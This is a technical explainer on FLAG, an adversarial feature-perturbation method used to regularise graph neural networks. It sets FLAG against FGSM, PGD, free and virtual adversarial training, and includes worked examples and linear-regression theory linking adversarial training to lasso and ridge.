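# Adversarial feature perturbation as a regulariser: FLAG, adversarial robustness and generalisation

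## Perturbing inputs during training: the background

Adversarial training shifts each training input slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the shifted input. Researchers developed it in the 2010s mainly as a defence, because neural networks that classified photographs well failed on copies with changes too small for a person to notice. Training on such copies made the networks harder to fool. It also raises accuracy on unaltered data in some cases and lowers it in others. *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs), which aims to raise that accuracy for models trained on graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations.

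### Training and overfitting

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. For an input x with a known label y, a loss function L(θ, x, y) gives a number that is large when the network's prediction is far from the label. Training lowers this number by gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers and so finds how fast the loss would change with each weight. Every weight then moves a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

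$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here τ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the move. In practice the gradient is an average over a small batch of examples, and training repeats the update thousands of times.

A neural network is trained to reduce its loss on the training examples, but its job is to handle examples it was not trained on. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning defines overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution, and regularisation as the name for techniques against it. A regulariser is useful only if it lowers the test error, and closing the gap between training and test error is not enough. Two models trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) illustrate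 this. A small network with two hidden layers made no errors on its training images and 1.64% errors on the test images. A linear classifier under extremely heavy weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had no such gap, but it was useless, with 21.2% errors in training and 20% in testing.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that the usual deep network architectures for image recognition or text classification can all reach zero training error, so often the only way to improve them further is to reduce overfitting. Besides weight decay, the common tools for this are dropout, which switches off random units during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirrored photographs. Adversarial perturbation is a kind of data augmentation in which the alteration depends on the current state of the model.

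### The gradient with respect to the input

With one more application of the chain rule, backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as well as the weights. This gradient measures how fast the loss would change if each pixel or feature changed. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB*, a method for language models, that a pass which computes the input's gradient also yields the weights' gradient with almost no extra computation. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against their gradient, whereas an ascent step raises it by moving the input along its own gradient while the weights stay fixed. The resulting change to the input, written δ, is an adversarial perturbation.

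The perturbation δ has to stay small, so its norm must not exceed a limit ε, called the radius. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ, so limiting it caps the change to each feature separately. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so limiting it caps the total change and lets one feature change more if the others change less.

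Which norm applies decides what the best step looks like. Suppose an input has two features and the loss has gradient (3, −4) there. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 the most damaging move is (0.1, −0.1), which uses the full allowance on both features and raises the loss by about 0.7. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 it is (0.06, −0.08), which follows the gradient exactly and raises the loss by about 0.5. In general, with g for the input's gradient, the two steps are

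$$\delta_\infty = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_2 = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

The left-hand formula is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why so slight a change can do harm. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, an FGSM step changes the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. For an image of 784 pixels, with every weight of size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the score would move by 19.6. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.25 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.7. When FGSM was applied to a real linear model, a logistic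 regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, ε = 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the same contrast between chosen and random changes. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy on digits to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hard to read, left about half of them correctly classified.

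### The min-max objective and PGD

FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting point, and a network's loss curves away from it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore wrote down what an ideal defence would solve and treated FGSM as one rough attempt at it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

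For fixed weights, the attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation within the radius that increases the loss most. The trainer then chooses weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible, which is the outer minimisation. If the resulting value is near zero, no permitted perturbation can fool the model.

For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several short steps in place of one long one:

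$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)) \big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the point to the permitted region if a step takes it outside. For the ℓ∞ norm, Π clips each feature to within ε of its original value. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 inside a radius of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Without clipping, these steps could move a pixel 14 levels from its random starting point and take it outside that radius. For the ℓ2 norm, the normalised gradient replaces the sign of the gradient. Zhu and colleagues use this version and compute the norm over all the word vectors of a sentence, joined into one long vector.

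PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar loss values. This is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks will not find perturbations with much higher loss. They handled the outer problem by training on the perturbed inputs as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this for smooth functions. Their networks were not smooth, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

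The price is time. An attack with K ascent steps needs K passes forward and backward through the network before the weights move once.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what the radius is for

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test data that an attacker has altered within a stated limit, so it depends on the attacker as well as the model. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD, all at the same radius. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

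Robustness training aims for accuracy on adversarially perturbed inputs, so its radius depends on the attacks the model must withstand. A limit of 8 levels out of 255 makes sense for photographs because people hardly notice such a change. Someone who uses adversarial training as a regulariser wants clean accuracy, so they can tune the radius on held-out clean data. The best value may be far too small to matter for security. Some domains have no natural radius because, as Kong and colleagues observe, there is no established threshold below which a change to a graph's node features or to word vectors is imperceptible.

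Perturbations used as a regulariser also do not have to be feasible attacks. A language model represents each word as a vector of continuous numbers, called its embedding. A perturbed embedding generally does not correspond to any word, so an attacker who can only type text could not produce it. Zhu and colleagues perturb embeddings anyway because they want the effect on training, not an adversarial sentence.

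### How the two aims came apart

Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, suggested from the start that training on them might improve generalisation as well as robustness. A small MNIST network trained this way got below 1.2% test error, against 1.6% with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with well-tuned dropout. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer, and finding the perturbations was slow.

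FGSM made adversarial inputs quick to compute. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM inputs, and called this an effective regulariser. On MNIST, it reduced the test error of a network that already used dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network overfitted without adversarial training, with an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% with it. Error on FGSM-attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training therefore improved both generalisation and robustness, but robustness much more. The drop from 0.94% to 0.782% amounts to about sixteen of MNIST's 10,000 test images, and they called their best figure statistically indistinguishable from an earlier method's 0.79%.

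In 2017, Mądry and colleagues established the standard form of adversarial training for robustness. They dropped the clean half of the training mixture, used a stronger attack (PGD) and judged success by robust accuracy. Their networks needed far more capacity than clean classification requires, and small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting a single class for every input.

By then a second line of work had gone the other way. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, started from overfitting, with security nowhere in the motivation. Their premise was that a good model's output should change smoothly with its input, so training should penalise the model in whatever direction its output changes fastest. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) looks for the perturbation r that moves the model's predicted probabilities furthest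 from its own prediction on the clean input, and adds that distance to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{loss on labelled data} \; + \; \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max_{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} D\big[\, p(y \mid x), \; p(y \mid x + r) \,\big]$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term does not use the true label, which is why the method is called "virtual" and why it can also smooth the model around unlabelled examples.

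Leaving out the label means that an FGSM step has no direction to follow, because the divergence has its minimum of zero at r = 0 and its gradient there is also zero. VAT uses the curvature instead. It starts from a tiny random displacement, takes the gradient at that point, and rescales it to length ε. Repeating this would approach the direction of greatest curvature, but one round was enough in practice, which keeps the total computation within about three times that of ordinary training.

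*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) gives a fuller account of the method and compares its test error with those of the most similar methods when all labels are available. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not include adversarial training with labels.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| Random perturbation | 0.84% | 6.30% |
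| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0.79% | – |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 0.71% | – |
| VAT | 0.64% | 5.81% |

Random perturbations, which use no gradient, give roughly half of VAT's improvement here. Choosing the direction helped much more when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled digits, the error was 6.81% with random perturbation and 1.36% with VAT.

### Message passing in a graph neural network

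On images and sentences, a perturbation to one example affects the prediction for that example only. Graphs are different. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and each node carries a vector of features: in a citation network the nodes are papers, the edges are citations and the features might record which words a paper contains. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts something about a node, an edge or the whole graph. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that many such networks follow one scheme, message passing. In each layer, every node v collects a message from each neighbour w and updates its own state h:

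$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = U_\ell\Big( h_v^{(\ell)}, \; \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_\ell\big( h_v^{(\ell)}, \, h_w^{(\ell)}, \, e_{vw} \big) \Big)$$

Here ℓ indexes the layers, N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, and e holds any edge features. The network learns M, which computes the messages, and U, which combines their sum with the node's previous state. Each node's initial state is its feature vector. To predict a property of a whole graph, such as a molecule, a final function pools all the node states.

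Suppose three nodes are connected in a row, A–B–C, and each has one feature. The graph convolutional network (GCN) in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) computes each node's new state as a weighted sum of its own state and its neighbours'. A neighbour's weight is one over the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, counting each node's connection to itself. A and C therefore have degree 2 and B has degree 3, so A passes 1/√6, or about 0.41, of its value to B and keeps half for itself. If A's feature increases by 0.1, and we assume for simplicity that the learned weights equal 1 and all states are positive, the states change as follows.

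| Node | Input | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| B | 0 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.017 |

C's state has changed even though C has no edge to A, because B passed the change along. With k layers, a node's prediction depends on every node within k steps. The gradient follows the same paths backwards, so even if C is the only labelled node, the loss at C has a gradient with respect to A's feature, and an ascent step will perturb A.

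Unlabelled nodes matter in this setting because they are usually the majority. Kipf and Welling trained on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers with 1,433 word features each, using the features of every paper but the labels of only about 5%.

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, used the same coupling to attack models. In their "influencer attack", the attacker changes other nodes but not the target, much as a fraudster might use hijacked accounts to change how a system classifies an account the fraudster doesn't control. Their attacker could only switch binary features on or off and add or remove edges, so small gradient steps were of little use. A training method isn't restricted in this way and can add 0.01 to a feature that is always 0 or 1 in the data.

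## How FLAG trains a graph network, step by step

FLAG changes how ordinary training computes the weight gradient, but leaves the network, the optimiser and the graph's edges unchanged. Before each weight update, it runs M forward and backward passes instead of one, each with a different perturbation of the node features, and then updates the weights with the average of the M gradients. Kong and colleagues implement FLAG in about a dozen lines of code and set M to 3 in all their experiments.

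### The algorithm

Let X be the matrix of node features, with one row for each node, and let δ be a perturbation of the same shape. One weight update goes like this:

1. Draw every entry of δ at random from the uniform distribution on [−α, α], where α is the step size.
2. Run the network on X + δ, compute the loss on the labelled nodes and backpropagate. This single pass gives the gradient with respect to the weights and the gradient with respect to δ.
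3. Add 1/M of the weight gradient to a running total, without changing the weights.
4. Move every entry of δ by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until M passes are complete, then update the weights once, using the running total.

In symbols, with δ₁ for the initial noise and τ for the learning rate:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, X + \delta_t, y)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{M} \sum_{t=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, X + \delta_t, y)$$

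The sum contains M perturbations, but only M − 1 ascent steps affect it. The published pseudo-code also takes an ascent step after the last pass, but no later pass uses the result. The PyTorch code in an earlier version of the paper, *FLAG* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2020), omits that step. With M = 3, the network therefore trains on random noise, on the same noise plus one ascent step, and on the same noise plus two.

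Because a step uses only the sign of the gradient, every feature moves by the full α even if its gradient is tiny. All the nodes in a graph move together, since they share one loss. A paper linked to several labelled papers gets a single shift that raises their combined loss but may lower the loss on some of them. If a node is too far from every labelled node for message passing to connect them, its gradient is zero and it keeps its initial noise.

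The earlier version's pseudo-code divides the gradient by the ℓ2 norm of the whole matrix, but the code printed with it takes the gradient's sign. The difference matters when reusing a published step size, α. Under the ℓ2 rule, α is the length of the entire move, spread over every feature of every node. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers from the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a typical feature would then move less than a four-hundredth as far as under the sign rule. The implementation in the Python library mooon takes the sign and defaults to three passes and α = 0.001.

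### "Free" training and stale gradients

The word "free" in FLAG's name comes from *Adversarial Training for Free!* by Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), who wanted to reduce the computation needed for robustness training. PGD training with K ascent steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, counting the pass that updates the weights. Each of the K passes that build the perturbation could also produce a weight gradient, but PGD training does not use it.

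Free training uses both gradients from every pass to update the weights and the perturbation at the same time. It does this m times in a row on each minibatch, so each image receives several ascent steps. It also divides the number of epochs (runs through the training data) by m, so the total number of passes and weight updates matches ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained a network this way with m = 8 in 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its robust accuracy against a twenty-step PGD attack was 46.8%, slightly above the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' network. Its clean accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell with more repetitions, from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10. Repetition alone did limited harm, since a network trained with each minibatch repeated 16 times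 but no perturbation still had higher clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network.

Free training has a flaw that Zhu and colleagues call the "stale gradient" problem. Each pass computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation together and then updates both, so each update is based on the other's old value. Suppose a linear model should give an input a high score, and one of its weights is −0.01. The ascent step increases the corresponding feature, because that lowers the score. If the weight update from the same pass moves the weight to +0.002, the increased feature now raises the score, and the perturbation makes the example easier instead of harder. Zhu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with large steps, and free training takes steps as long as the whole perturbation radius.

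FLAG avoids this by keeping the weights fixed until all M passes are finished, a technique taken from FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues' method for language models. Every perturbation is then computed using the same weights that the accumulated gradient will update. The network also no longer updates its weights several times in a row on the same examples. Accumulation needs little memory, because PyTorch adds each new weight gradient to the stored total and only one pass has to be in memory at a time. Running M perturbed copies of a graph as one large batch would take about M times as much. Kong and colleagues criticise the memory use of earlier graph methods based on virtual adversarial training, which compute a clean loss and an adversarial loss together and so need at least twice the memory of ordinary training.

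Some staleness remains if the network uses dropout. The PyTorch code runs every pass in training mode, so each pass switches off a different random set of units, and a perturbation computed with one set off is then used with another set off. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the same units off for all the passes of an update, but FLAG's code does not do this.

Simultaneous updates may have some advantages. In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) proved bounds suggesting that free training can have a smaller gap between training and test performance than PGD training, and their image experiments supported this. But their theory concerns the gap in loss under attack, so it doesn't establish that free training gives better accuracy on clean data, which is FLAG's purpose. Free training is also still used for robustness, as in the adversarially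 trained models of *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

### How much of FLAG is free

FLAG saves less computation than free training because it holds the weights fixed between updates. In three passes, free training updates the weights three times and FLAG updates them once. If FLAG runs for the usual number of epochs, it needs three times as many passes as ordinary training, though each pass also gives it the weight gradient without an extra pass.

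A user can instead cut the number of epochs by a factor of M. Kong and colleagues timed this with a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, on ogbn-products, an OGB network of 2.4 million products. Ordinary training for 100 epochs took 88 minutes on one graphics card. The shortened FLAG run took 91 minutes but made only a third as many weight updates. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025), a drug-discovery paper that uses FLAG as a baseline, describes its overhead as minimal, which is fair for memory but true of time only with the shorter schedule.

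With M = 3, FLAG takes three passes per weight update, one fewer than three-step PGD. Two-step PGD also takes three passes, and if it starts from the same noise and its perturbation isn't clipped, it ends with the same perturbation that FLAG uses on its third pass. But PGD updates the weights using only the gradient at that perturbation, while FLAG also uses the weight gradients from its first two passes.

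### Random noise at the start

Free training starts each minibatch from the final perturbation of the previous one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, saw little reason why a perturbation made for one set of images should suit another. They suspected that the benefit came simply from a nonzero start, and tested this on CIFAR-10 with single-step training. Robust accuracy was 0% when the perturbation started at zero, 42.4% when it started from the previous minibatch's perturbation and 44.0% when it started from random noise. FLAG also starts from random noise, drawn afresh for every update. The experiment measured resistance to attack, so it gives no direct evidence that the noise improves clean accuracy.

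Because of the noise, FLAG never trains on the exact clean input. Its loss has no clean term, unlike the losses in Goodfellow and colleagues' training mixture and virtual adversarial training. The closest equivalent is the first pass, before any gradient step has updated the noise. With α = 0.001, that pass changes each feature by at most 0.001, so in practice it has much the same effect as a clean term. With a larger step size the two differ more, and the network still receives clean features at test time.

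### No projection, but still a limit

FLAG drops PGD's projection, so it doesn't need a radius ε. Node features have no natural radius to use. Kong and colleagues also note that earlier work found large perturbations can help generalisation, and that dropping ε leaves one less setting to tune.

The perturbation is still bounded. The initial noise changes a feature by at most α, and each of the M − 1 moves that follow changes it by at most another α, so the network never trains on a feature more than Mα from its true value. Projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball of radius Mα would therefore change nothing. The earlier version of the paper calls the method an "unbounded attack", which is misleading, since M and α fix the limit before training starts. For graph networks, Kong and colleagues used step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.01, which with three passes gives limits between 0.0003 and 0.03 per feature.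 The step size now controls both how far each move goes and how far the perturbation can get in total.

Within that limit, the perturbations vary in size. If a feature's gradient keeps the same sign from pass to pass, and the noise is independent of it, the typical (root-mean-square) change to the feature is 0.58α on the first pass, 1.15α on the second and 2.08α on the third. Three-step PGD from the same noise, with no clipping, would train only on changes of about 3.06α. Kong and colleagues measured the sizes for a GCN on ogbn-arxiv and found that, as expected, PGD's perturbations clustered around one size while FLAG's covered a broader range. They call this multi-scale augmentation and argue for it by analogy with photographs, where a mixture of crops, colour changes and blurring teaches a network more than any one alone. The measurement confirms that FLAG produces more varied perturbations,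 but not that the variety improves accuracy.

### Larger steps for unlabelled nodes

For node classification, FLAG can use a larger step size for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones. Kong and colleagues call this weighted perturbation. They reason that distant neighbours should affect a node's prediction less than near ones, so the network should tolerate larger changes to distant nodes without changing its prediction.

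The argument is about distance, but the rule sets the step size by whether a node is labelled. The two agree if every neighbour of a labelled node is unlabelled, which the pseudo-code assumes. This is a reasonable approximation on ogbn-products, where only 8% of the nodes are in the training set, but a poor one on ogbn-arxiv, where 54% are and many labelled papers presumably cite each other. The published settings are consistent with this. Kong and colleagues doubled the step for unlabelled nodes on ogbn-products, but on ogbn-arxiv they did so only for the GAT and used equal steps for the other graph networks.

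Tasks that label a whole graph, such as predicting whether a molecule has some property, don't distinguish labelled from unlabelled nodes, so FLAG uses the same step size for every node.

### Features that are codes

Some node features are codes rather than quantities. An atom's type, for instance, may be stored as a whole number that identifies a row in a table of embeddings. Adding 0.01 to the code for carbon would give a number with no row in the table. Kong and colleagues therefore convert such features to embeddings first and perturb those, much as Zhu and colleagues do with words. Features that use a 0 or 1 to record whether a paper contains a word need no embedding, so FLAG can perturb them directly.

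Embeddings make the step size harder to interpret, because training adjusts them along with the other weights. If the embedding vectors grow longer, a fixed step size α changes them proportionally less. A step size of 0.008 for embedded atom types therefore isn't comparable with 0.008 for word features.

### A worked example

A logistic model with two features and weights w = (2, −1) is small enough to work through by hand. The input x = (1, 0) has the label +1. The margin is the label times the score w·x, so it is positive when the model classifies the input correctly, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The example uses α = 0.1 and M = 3, and starts from zero noise to keep the numbers simple.

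The margin on the clean input is 2.0. Raising the first feature would increase the score and raising the second would reduce it, so the ascent step lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. This reduces the margin by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The weights stay fixed between passes, so the next step changes the features and the margin by the same amounts.

| Pass | Perturbation | Perturbed input | Margin | Loss |
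|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1.0, 0.0) | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| 2 | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 | 0.168 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.220 |

The mean of these losses is 0.172, and FLAG trains the network to reduce it. Three-step PGD from the same start, with a radius of at least 0.3, would take one more step and train only at (0.7, 0.3), where the margin is 1.1 and the loss is 0.287. Two-step PGD, which needs the same three passes as FLAG, would train only at the point where the margin is 1.4.

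The weight updates also differ. For this model, the weight gradient is −s times the perturbed input, where s = 1/(1 + e^margin) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. On FLAG's three passes, s is 0.119, 0.154 and 0.198, and the average gradient is (−0.139, −0.018). With a learning rate of 1, the three methods change the weights as follows.

| Training method | First weight | Second weight |
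|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | −1 |
| Ordinary training | 2.119 | −1 |
| FLAG | 2.139 | −0.982 |
| Three-step PGD | 2.175 | −0.925 |

Ordinary training does not change the second weight because the second feature is zero in the clean input. FLAG adds a small positive value to that feature. The negative weight turns this value into a lower score, so the update moves the weight towards zero. PGD has the same effect, but about four times as strong.

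With the noise restored, the margin on the first pass can be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.3, so FLAG sometimes starts with an input that is easier than the clean one. In the worst case, the noise is (−0.1, 0.1) and the three margins are 1.7, 1.4 and 1.1. The last perturbation is then (−0.3, 0.3), which is at the limit of Mα.

### FLAG beside PGD training

The two methods also differ in how researchers choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the network's weights, to keep without looking at the test data. Kong and colleagues follow the usual practice on OGB and report the test score of the checkpoint that scores best on clean validation data. In robustness training, the relevant score is the one under attack. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robust test performance can get worse as training continues, so the choice of checkpoint matters. Selecting the checkpoint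 by robust error on held-out CIFAR-10 images gave a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% that was the lowest of any checkpoint.

| | FLAG | PGD robustness training |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | No separate setting; at most Mα per feature | ε, chosen to match the attack |
| Projection | None | After each ascent step |
| Perturbations trained on | All M, starting with the noise | Only the last |
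| Passes per weight update | M (3 in the published experiments) | K + 1 (8 for seven-step PGD) |
| Score used to select the model | Clean validation score | Robust validation score |

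## Linear and kernel regression, where the effect can be computed exactly

Linear regression has a formula for the worst perturbation. The formula shows that adversarial training adds a penalty on large coefficients to the ordinary loss, and that the penalty gets stronger when the model fits the data poorly. Deep networks have no such formula, so PGD and FLAG search for a damaging perturbation in small steps.

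### The worst-case squared error

A linear regression predicts a number y with the weighted sum xᵀβ, where β is the vector of coefficients. Its residual is r = y − xᵀβ and its loss is r². If an attacker adds δ to the input, the prediction changes by δᵀβ and the residual becomes r − δᵀβ. To maximise the loss, the attacker makes δᵀβ as large in magnitude as the radius allows, with the opposite sign to r.

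The largest value of δᵀβ over all perturbations of norm 1 or less is called the dual norm of β, written ‖β‖∗. With the best steps from the opening section, it works out as the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, under an ℓ∞ limit, and as the ℓ2 norm itself under an ℓ2 limit. A radius of ε can therefore move the prediction by at most ε‖β‖∗, which gives

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \big( y - (x+\delta)^\top \beta \big)^2 = \big( |y - x^\top \beta| + \varepsilon \lVert \beta \rVert_* \big)^2$$

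Suppose the residual is 1, the coefficients are (1, −0.5) and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.2. The attacker lowers the first feature by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. The prediction falls by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, the residual grows to 1.3, and the squared error rises from 1 to 1.69. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, the squared error would rise only to 1.50.

Multiplying out the square and averaging over n training examples separates the penalty from the ordinary loss:

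$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2 \; + \; 2\varepsilon \lVert \beta \rVert_* \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i| \; + \; \varepsilon^2 \lVert \beta \rVert_*^2$$

For the single example above, the three terms are 1, 0.6 and 0.09. The middle term penalises the norm of β in proportion to the average size of the residuals, so the strength of the penalty depends on how well the model currently fits. In most regularisers, the user fixes that strength in advance.

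Linear classifiers have a similar formula. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for the usual convex losses, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖β‖∗. In the logistic example of the previous section, the step size was 0.1 and the weights (2, −1) have an ℓ1 norm of 3, so each ascent step lowered the margin by 0.3.

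The perturbation lowers the margin inside the loss, so it adds less to the loss when the classifier is already confident. Lowering the margin by 0.3 adds 0.041 to the logistic loss when the margin is 2, but less than 0.001 when the margin is 6. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with ordinary ℓ1 weight decay, whose penalty remains however confident the classifier becomes. In their experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, whereas an ℓ1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on the training set.

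### Lasso, ridge and sparse solutions

The expanded formula resembles two standard regression methods: lasso, which minimises the mean squared error plus λ‖β‖₁, and ridge regression, which adds λ‖β‖₂² instead. In both, λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared these methods with adversarial training on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements such as age and blood pressure to predict the disease's progression a year later. As they increased the radius, the coefficients from ℓ∞-adversarial training followed nearly the same paths as lasso's did when they increased λ.

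Like lasso, ℓ∞-adversarial training gave sparse solutions, in which some coefficients are exactly zero. When a coefficient moves from zero to a small value b, an ℓ1 penalty increases in proportion to |b|. The best value is therefore zero unless the feature reduces the squared error by more than the penalty increases. Ridge adds only λb², which is negligible when b is small, so it shrinks coefficients but rarely sets them to zero.

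The 2023 paper gives conditions under which adversarial training matches lasso exactly. The features must have mean zero, the outcomes must be positive, and the coefficients must be small enough that no prediction can exceed its target. The residuals are then all positive, and their average equals the average outcome whatever the coefficients are. The strength of the penalty therefore does not depend on the fit, so each adversarial solution is also a lasso solution for some λ, although no formula converts ε into λ. Without these conditions, the match is approximate.

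Ridge and ℓ2-adversarial training agree less closely. In the diabetes data, ridge coefficients shrank gradually towards zero as λ grew, whereas the adversarial coefficients all dropped to zero at a radius of about 0.3. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate, for any dataset, the radius beyond which all the adversarial coefficients are zero.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, recovers ridge regression by following the training process instead of comparing solutions. For a linear model trained by gradient descent on a stream of Gaussian data, ℓ2-adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both change during training. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression.

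### Fitting the training data exactly

When a linear model has more coefficients than training examples, many choices of β usually fit the training data perfectly. The one with the smallest norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge approaches the ℓ2 version as λ shrinks to zero, but never reaches it while λ is positive. By contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2022 that the minimum-norm interpolator is itself a solution to adversarial training at every radius below some positive threshold. Their 2023 paper gives the exact threshold.

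A single training example shows why. Let y = 1 and let x have length 1. The best β has the form ax, where a = 0 predicts zero and a = 1 fits the example exactly. For a between 0 and 1, the adversarial loss is the square of (1 − a) + εa. This expression is linear in a, falling when ε is below 1, so that a = 1 is best, and rising when ε is above 1, so that a = 0 is best. Ridge instead gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows.

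| Penalty setting (ε or λ) | Best a, adversarial training | Best a, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

In a model with many more coefficients than examples, tuning a small radius may achieve nothing, because every radius below the threshold gives the same solution. For ℓ2 perturbations, gradient descent started from zero coefficients already finds that solution without any perturbation. Even a tiny ℓ∞ perturbation makes a difference, because it selects the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm instead.

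Whether interpolation is good enough depends on the data. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genetic markers. With 1,000 markers, well-tuned ℓ∞-adversarial training and lasso both had clearly lower test error than the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator, but the difference largely disappeared as they added markers.

### A radius that does not depend on the noise

Choosing λ for lasso is awkward because the right value depends on how noisy the outcomes are. The standard guarantee on lasso's error holds only if λ exceeds a level proportional to the noise, which the user normally does not know. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for ℓ∞-adversarial training. Writing w for the vector of noise in the outcomes and X for the matrix of inputs, the two conditions are

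$$\lambda > \frac{3}{n} \lVert X^\top w \rVert_\infty, \qquad \varepsilon > \frac{3 \lVert X^\top w \rVert_\infty}{\lVert w \rVert_1}$$

Doubling the noise doubles the required λ but leaves the required ε unchanged, because the noise cancels between the numerator and the denominator. In the expanded formula, the penalty on ‖β‖₁ has strength 2ε times the average residual, so noisier data strengthen the penalty without a change in ε.

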